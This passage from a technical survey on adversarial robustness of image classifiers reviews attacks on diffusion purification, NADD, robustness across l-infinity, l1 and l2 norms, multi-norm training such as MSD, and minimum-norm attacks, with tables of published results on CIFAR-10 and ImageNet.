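Attackers first responded with special methods. DiffAttack adds a second loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images away from the originals, and it processes the denoising steps in segments to save memory. DiffHammer concentrates on the random paths that are easiest to fool, because Wang, Fu and colleagues found that averaging gradients over all paths can pull the attack in conflicting directions.

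Kassis and colleagues found that standard attacks work better than these if the gradients are correct. Their tool saves the image at every denoising step, then goes back through the steps, recomputing each one to obtain its gradient. This avoids storing the whole computation and allows up to 128 draws per gradient on CIFAR-10. They also found several errors in earlier code:

- A widely used software library rounds the time steps, so the forward and backward passes could run the diffusion model at slightly different times.
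- Some purifiers use the original image to guide the denoising, but attacks had ignored the gradient through that route.
- Attackers had often averaged too few draws, partly because their code processed them one at a time.

With these errors fixed, worst-case robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table above, which don't use the worst of several draws. A model that is right 84% of the time on every attacked image would score about 17% on the worst of ten draws. But stricter scoring doesn't explain the whole fall, because AutoAttack with correct gradients also did much better than earlier attacks when Kassis and colleagues scored only one draw.

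They also explain why purification fails, even though a diffusion model is usually said to move any image back towards realistic ones, where the classifier is reliable. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and the attacker's gradient passes through it, so a perturbation can steer the denoising towards an image that the classifier gets wrong.

A majority vote over several purified copies of an image kept some robustness against norm-limited attacks. Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote with a low-frequency attack, which reduced accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It changes neighbouring pixels together, and such changes are harder to purify away than scattered ones. The attack limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure instead of an l-infinity budget, so it doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, though it undermines the hope that purification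 protects against any small change.

Newer purifiers reportedly withstand this attack too. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy under the attack on CIFAR-10 for both one-step denoising and a newer version of DiffPure, but substantially greater robustness for its own method, including against examples transferred from that version of DiffPure. An independent attack designed for the new method would be a stronger test.

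### NADD

NADD (Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence) uses far more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the image back towards the input. The forward process adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 on CIFAR-10, in the diffusion model's units. NADD then picks a random target x̄ in a ring around the input, close enough to keep its content but not so close that it copies the perturbation. At each denoising step, it mixes the diffusion model's result with this target:

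$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,x_{\text{denoised}} + w\,\bar x$$

The mixing stops once the noise level falls to 0.585, and the diffusion model finishes the purification alone. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the mixing to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping the mixing earlier improved l-infinity robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

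It is unclear from the published settings what the extra noise does. With w at about 0.9, each step replaces most of the current image with one based on the input, so very little of the starting noise should remain after a few steps. Yet robust accuracy improved as the starting noise rose to 16. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model". That sounds like gradient masking, although they state that NADD doesn't rely on it.

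Their main PGD test was more careful than many, with 200 steps, 20 draws per gradient and gradients computed through the full purifier. But it used only 512 test images, and they leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work. One such attack could skip the high-noise steps, start from the target at the noise level where mixing stops, and then test the resulting images on the full defence.

NADD's ImageNet result needs similar caution. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. The figure comes from AutoAttack, which was the weaker attack against every purifier on CIFAR-10. The four adversarially trained models in the comparison also date from 2019 to 2021. On CIFAR-10, newer adversarially trained networks reach 74% to 75% under AutoAttack, above NADD's 71%.

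The gain in speed is clearer. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for eight rounds of Lee and Kim's version. A majority vote over 11 purified copies would raise NADD's time to about 12 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network needs only one ordinary run of the classifier.

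## Robustness to other norms and to larger perturbations

Researchers usually test a defence with l-infinity attacks at a single budget. A real attacker may change a few pixels by a large amount or exceed the budget. Adversarially trained networks keep some of their robustness in both cases, but how much depends heavily on the norm and budget used in training.

### The shape of the budgets

None of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets contains another:

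| Budget | Largest change to one value | Change if all 3,072 values move equally | Values that can move by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 3,072 |
| l2, 0.5 | 127/255 | 2.3/255 | 254 |
| l1, 12 | 255/255 | 1.0/255 | 382 |

An l1 attacker can turn twelve values from black to white, or make smaller changes to more of them.

A linear classifier shows why resisting one attacker can mean giving in to another. For weights w, the largest drop in score is ε‖w‖₁ under an l-infinity attack, ε‖w‖₂ under an l2 attack and ε‖w‖∞ (ε times the largest weight) under an l1 attack. The three classifiers below have weights of the same total l2 length:

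| Weights | l-infinity drop | l2 drop | l1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 382 of size 0.028 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| One of size 0.55 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The last entry is 0.55 because one pixel value can't change by more than its full range. Only the middle classifier withstands all three attacks on an image with a score of 0.5. Training against l-infinity attacks alone favours the bottom classifier, which relies on a single pixel value.

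Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks. In their example, an input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1 and usually matching the label, and many weak features, each normally distributed with a small mean that has the same sign as the label. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03 and standard deviation 1, their sum alone identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature to that of the other class, and an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the sign of the strong feature.

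An input from class A has A's strong feature and B's weak ones after the l-infinity attack. An input from class B has the same mixture after the l1 attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so when it gets one right it gets the other wrong, and its accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%. Always guessing the same class achieves the same total. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. Real images don't have this structure, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 do much better than the theorem's worst case.

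### Which robustness carries over

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separately for each norm. They tested it on 1,000 images with a range of attacks, at budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. The last column gives union robustness, the share of images that withstand the attacks of every norm:

| Trained for | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
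|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| l1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Training for l-infinity carried over well to l2 but poorly to l1. Training for l2 gave better protection overall. The l1-trained network did reasonably well against the l1 version of PGD, but even l1 attacks broke it when they didn't use gradients.

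Tramèr and Boneh had much more success with l1 training. Their wide ResNet, trained at an l1 budget of about 7.8, kept 66.2% accuracy under l1 attacks of that size and 53.4% under l-infinity attacks of 4/255. The same architecture trained against l-infinity attacks kept 71.0% under l-infinity attacks but only 16.4% under l1 attacks. The training attack may explain why the two studies disagree. The ordinary l1 steepest step changes only one pixel value at a time, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack, SLIDE, that changes a chosen percentage of them. When they kept this percentage fixed throughout training, the network overfitted to the attack and wasn't robust to others, so they had to draw it at random, changing between 0.5% and 20% of the values at each step.

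Newer networks follow the same pattern. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 20 CIFAR-10 models in every norm. Each figure below is the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from their own set of attacks:

| Network | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained for l-infinity | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-18 from the same paper, trained for l2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
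| A network trained for l1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| Maini and colleagues' network, trained for all three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two ResNet-18s, l2 training gives 13 points less l-infinity accuracy than l-infinity training but 39 points more l1 accuracy. Of the twelve l-infinity-trained networks in the survey, eleven have between 4% and 15% accuracy under l1 attacks, and the other has 0% in all of these norms. Even networks with 68% l-infinity accuracy are weak against l1 attacks.

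Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, reached a similar conclusion with larger images. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack: those bounded in each of the three norms, changes to an image's JPEG representation, and elastic distortions, which bend the image. They tested every network against 32 attacks of various kinds and sizes. Compared with l-infinity training, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under l-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under all the others. Robustness to elastic distortion hardly carried over, and training against strong elastic distortions made networks less robust to the other four kinds of attack.

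Kang and colleagues also warn that the choice of perturbation budgets can determine the result of a comparison between norms. They showed that a badly chosen range made l1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. They think the range should run from a budget that a network can train against with almost no loss of clean accuracy to one that either defeats adversarial training or confuses people.

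### Masked gradients in a new norm

A network can have useful gradients for one norm and misleading ones for another. Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case on MNIST, where they trained small networks for l-infinity at 0.3 and for l2 at 2.0, then ran l2 attacks on both:

| Trained for | PGD | Boundary attack, no gradients | All l2 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
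| l2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Under PGD alone, the l-infinity network looks more robust to l2 attacks than the network trained for them. The cause is in its first layer, which learned to apply

$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big)$$

to each pixel x. Most of an MNIST picture is black, and an l-infinity attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, where z is still zero. An l2 attacker can raise it much further. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD has no way of telling which pixels to raise.

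The same thing happened when Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms at once. The networks learned the threshold, which resisted l-infinity attacks and hid the gradient from the l1 and l2 attacks used in training. Tests of a defence in a new norm should therefore include a gradient-free attack, even if the network passed every check for gradient masking in its original norm.

### Training for several norms

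The obvious remedy is to train against every norm. With three attacks available for each image, there are two simple ways to combine them:

$$\text{average:}\;\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p} \max_{\delta\in S_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\;\; \max_{p}\,\max_{\delta\in S_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here S_p is the set of perturbations within the budget for norm p. The averaging method trains on all three adversarial examples, while the worst-case method trains only on the one with the highest loss. In both methods, each attack uses only its own norm.

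Maini and colleagues instead merged the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take one step suited to each norm, and bring each result back within that norm's budget.
3. Keep whichever of the three results has the highest loss, and continue from there.

The steps point in quite different directions. For three pixel values with gradients of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, they are:

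| Norm | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| l2 | 0.86 | −0.43 | 0.29 |
| l1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, the l1 step moves several of the most important values, for the reason Tramèr and Boneh gave. An MSD step takes about as much computation as five forward passes (two for the gradient and three to compare the results), while three separate attacks would take six.

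These are the results for the same ResNet-18 and budgets as before:

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training for l-infinity alone, MSD lowered l-infinity accuracy by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 2.2, but tripled union robustness. Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case training for l-infinity and l1 lowered l-infinity accuracy a little more, from 71.0% to 65.7%, and raised accuracy against both norms from 16.4% to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, a single network could have reached 66.2% against both, which is the l1-trained network's accuracy against l1 attacks. Their multi-norm networks also classified every attacked training image correctly, which suggests that the networks were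 memorising and that more data might help.

MSD is also easier to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for worst-case training gave union robustness above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Worst-case training did better than averaging on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so a designer can't know in advance which of these simple methods will work better.

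The 2020 figures look too high. Maini and colleagues reported 48.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but Scionis and colleagues measured 35.5% for the multi-norm network they tested. The newer test used a slightly larger budget, 8/255 instead of 0.03, but that should account for only a point or two. Better attacks probably explain most of the rest, unless the two tests used different versions of the network. Union robustness can't exceed the lowest accuracy in any one norm, so this network's is at most 35.5%. The l2-trained ResNet-18 has a higher upper bound, 43.1%, without any multi-norm training. The two networks were trained with different recipes, so this doesn't show that l2 training is better than MSD, but a designer should include the l2-trained network as a baseline.

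A network can be made robust to several norms without training from scratch. Croce and Hein later fine-tuned networks that were already robust in one norm, training them briefly on l1 and l-infinity attacks. A newer method, RAMP, also uses fine-tuning and adds a loss term that keeps the network's outputs similar under attacks in two different norms.

Leaving out l2 is reasonable, as the linear classifier shows. If its score s survives both other attacks, then ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖∞ are each below s for their own budgets. Setting aside the limits on pixel values, this gives

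$$\|w\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty \;<\; \frac{s^2}{\varepsilon_\infty\,\varepsilon_1}$$

Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a positive score s, and its answer changes only if the score falls below zero. If no l-infinity attack of size 8/255 and no l1 attack of size 12 can change the answer, then an l2 attack of size 0.5 can lower the score by at most 0.81s, so the answer stays the same. A deep network isn't linear, so this bound doesn't apply, and its designer still has to test it against l2 attacks.

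### Attacks beyond the three norms

An attacker isn't limited to one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that spend part of the budget on one kind of change and the rest on another, against networks trained on both:

| Kinds of change, on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy when the attacker picks one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity and l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
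| l-infinity, with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Mixing two norms in one attack adds little to its strength. For a linear classifier it adds nothing, because the drop from a mixed attack is a weighted average of the drops from the pure attacks. Combining a small rotation with a small l-infinity change does clearly more damage than either alone. Training only against l-infinity attacks doesn't protect against this combination, since the l-infinity-trained network kept just 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between l-infinity changes and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels.

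*MultiRobustBench* (2023) is a leaderboard for robustness to many kinds of attack. It tests 16 defended models against nine kinds, including norm-limited changes, spatial transformations and colour changes, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. The defences had improved average accuracy across the attacks, but under the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because attacks are designed to cause errors, while random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time under any attack. The worst-case score also depends on how strong the strongest attacks are, so these models may still withstand milder versions of some attacks.

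### How l1 attacks use their budget

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far an l1 attack could move any single pixel value. Their main CIFAR-10 budget was 4, a third of the usual one. The accuracies below follow from their success rates for APGD without the extra limit:

| Network | Clean | l1 budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 95.0% | 3.8% |
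| Vision transformer, trained for l-infinity | 90.1% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-18, trained with MSD | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-18, trained for l1 | 87.1% | 79.5% |

At this budget, l-infinity training helps a good deal. The near-total failures come at 12.

Against ordinary networks, the attacks didn't need large changes to any one value. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some per-value limit of 32/255 or less, by spreading the same total change over more values. Against the l-infinity-trained transformer, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every limit that Shirian and colleagues tried, even 64/255. This is expected from the geometry, because a network trained against small changes everywhere should be most vulnerable to large changes in a few places.

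Their results also suggest that l1 attacks are still unreliable. On one ImageNet network, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images with no limit on individual values of the perturbation, and on 78.8% with a limit of 32/255. The unlimited attack could have used any perturbation that the limited one could, so it must have missed many adversarial examples. Published l1 accuracies therefore probably overstate the true values by more than published l-infinity accuracies do.

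A tester who wants to combine two limits should enforce both at every step. Shirian and colleagues tested APGD on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 92% of images when they enforced the limit throughout, and on 47% when they ran it without the limit and clipped the result afterwards. For a minimum-norm attack, clipping afterwards reduced the success rate from 92% to 4%.

### Accuracy as epsilon grows

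Robustness at one l-infinity budget says little about larger ones. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tested each version at all of them. These are accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Trained at | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
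| 1/255 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Accuracy falls faster beyond the training budget. The network trained at 2/255 loses about 8 points per unit of epsilon up to 2/255 and about 12 per unit from there to 4/255. It still has some robustness at four times its training budget.

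The table also shows that results at a single test budget can lead readers to choose the wrong network for another budget. The network trained at 2/255 is 7 points better than the one trained at 8/255 when both are tested at 2/255, but 13 points worse when both are tested at 8/255. When the attacker's budget is uncertain, training at 4/255 is a sensible compromise on these figures. The resulting network is within a point of the best result at test budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and 4.5 points behind at 8/255.

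The bottom-right figure is low compared with the 44.3% that Gonçalves and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, and robust overfitting may explain much of the difference, so the pattern across the table is more reliable than the individual figures.

### One network for many budgets

Hou and Liu wanted a single network that does as well at every budget as a network trained for it. Their threat conditional network (TCN) takes epsilon as a second input. It first turns epsilon into a list of waves with random frequencies ω:

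$$\Phi(\varepsilon) = \big[\sin(2\pi\omega\varepsilon),\; \cos(2\pi\omega\varepsilon)\big]$$

A small extra network converts this list into two numbers for each channel c, a scale Γ and a shift B, which adjust the channel's features z:

$$z_c \;\to\; \big(1+\Gamma_c(\varepsilon)\big)\,z_c + B_c(\varepsilon)$$

During training, the method draws the attack's budget at random, with extra probability on zero, and gives the same value to the network. The additions increase the number of weights by 4.6%.

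Hou and Liu state that TCN matches or beats the best specialised network at every budget and under every attack they tried. Their own AutoAttack results contradict this:

| Network | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained at 8/255 | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-18 with TCN | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet, trained at 8/255 | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| WideResNet with TCN | 46.6% | 24.5% |

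TCN gains up to two points under PGD but loses 6 and 13 points under AutoAttack. A gap of 20 points or more between the two attacks is a sign of gradient masking. TCN does better at small perturbation budgets. Under AutoAttack, it is slightly ahead of the best specialised network at 1/255 and about one to three points behind at 2/255.

The comparison also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's budget. The headline clean accuracy of 93.9% comes from setting epsilon to zero, but the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is then only 11.7%. A defender who doesn't know the budget has to fix epsilon at 8/255, which gives 87.4% on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training with a randomly drawn budget reaches 87.6%, although its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is six points lower.

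Hou and Liu also tested two methods that combine several networks. A plain ensemble averaged 65.1% across clean images and PGD attacks at the four budgets, and a mixture of robust experts called MoRE averaged 67.8%. Neither covered the range of budgets as well as a single network with a fifth of the weights, which averaged 69.8% when trained at 8/255 and 71.2% when trained with random budgets.

### Minimum-norm attacks

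Measuring the whole curve with PGD or AutoAttack means a new run for every budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, so one run covers them all. If d(x) is the smallest distance found for image x, robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images with a larger distance:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

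Suppose the distances for five images are 0 (already misclassified), 3, 6, 9 and 14, all divided by 255. Accuracy is then 80% on clean images, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

Scionis and colleagues combined several of these attacks and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. A greedy search on 17 models decided how to divide the computation, adding at each stage whatever gave the largest improvement per query. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the network. They then compared the result with AutoAttack on 13 other CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models at the usual budgets, allowing 12,000 queries per image:

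| Norm | Models on which the new attacks did at least as well | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the new attacks and needs at most about 6,700 queries. The new attacks are worth using for l2 and l1, or for computing the whole robustness curve. They are no substitute for Square Attack when a defence may mask gradients, because they all rely on gradients and Scionis and colleagues tested them only on adversarially trained models.

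A designer can also use the curves to reject a weak candidate early. More computation can only lower a curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, it will stay below it.

Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under the defences' curves to rank them without choosing a budget. On CIFAR-10, the network with the largest l-infinity area is about one point behind two others at 8/255, and it ranks 14th of 20 in l1 and 16th in l2. The area also counts very large budgets, at which a picture may no longer show its class, so the curve around a particular attacker's budget is a better guide to robustness against that attacker.

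### Ensembles, pruning and noise in other norms

Tests in several norms are rare outside adversarial training. Diffusion purification is the main exception among the noise defences. The DiffPure paper also reports tests against l2 attacks and spatial distortions, but with a kind of attack that Kassis and colleagues later showed to be too weak. Their low-frequency attack, which falls outside the usual norms, then broke it. Random Self-Ensemble's 86% accuracy was against an l2 attack.

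Rounding pixel values can make a classifier more robust to l-infinity attacks but less robust to l2 attacks. Maini and colleagues quote results for ABS, an MNIST classifier built from generative models. ABS kept 8% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 80% under l2 attacks. Rounding each input pixel to black or white changed these figures to 77% and 39%. An l2 attacker can push a few pixels past the rounding threshold, and rounding then enlarges those changes.

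The published comparisons of the pruning methods A3 and S2AP, and of the collaborative ensemble CEAT, use l-infinity attacks, and there seem to be no l1 figures for any of them. All three build on l-infinity adversarial training, so until someone tests them, it is safest to assume that they share its weakness to l1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to attacks in a different norm, may be robust to neither kind. If the ensemble averages their answers, an attacker only has to make the vulnerable member confidently wrong. Choosing one member at random is safer but still disappointing. With Tramèr and Boneh's two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each chosen half the time, accuracy could fall to the average of the members' scores, about 62% under l-infinity attacks and 41% under l1 attacks. The l1-trained network alone scores 53% and 66% under the same two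 attacks, and the network trained on both norms scores 61% even when the attacker chooses the norm.
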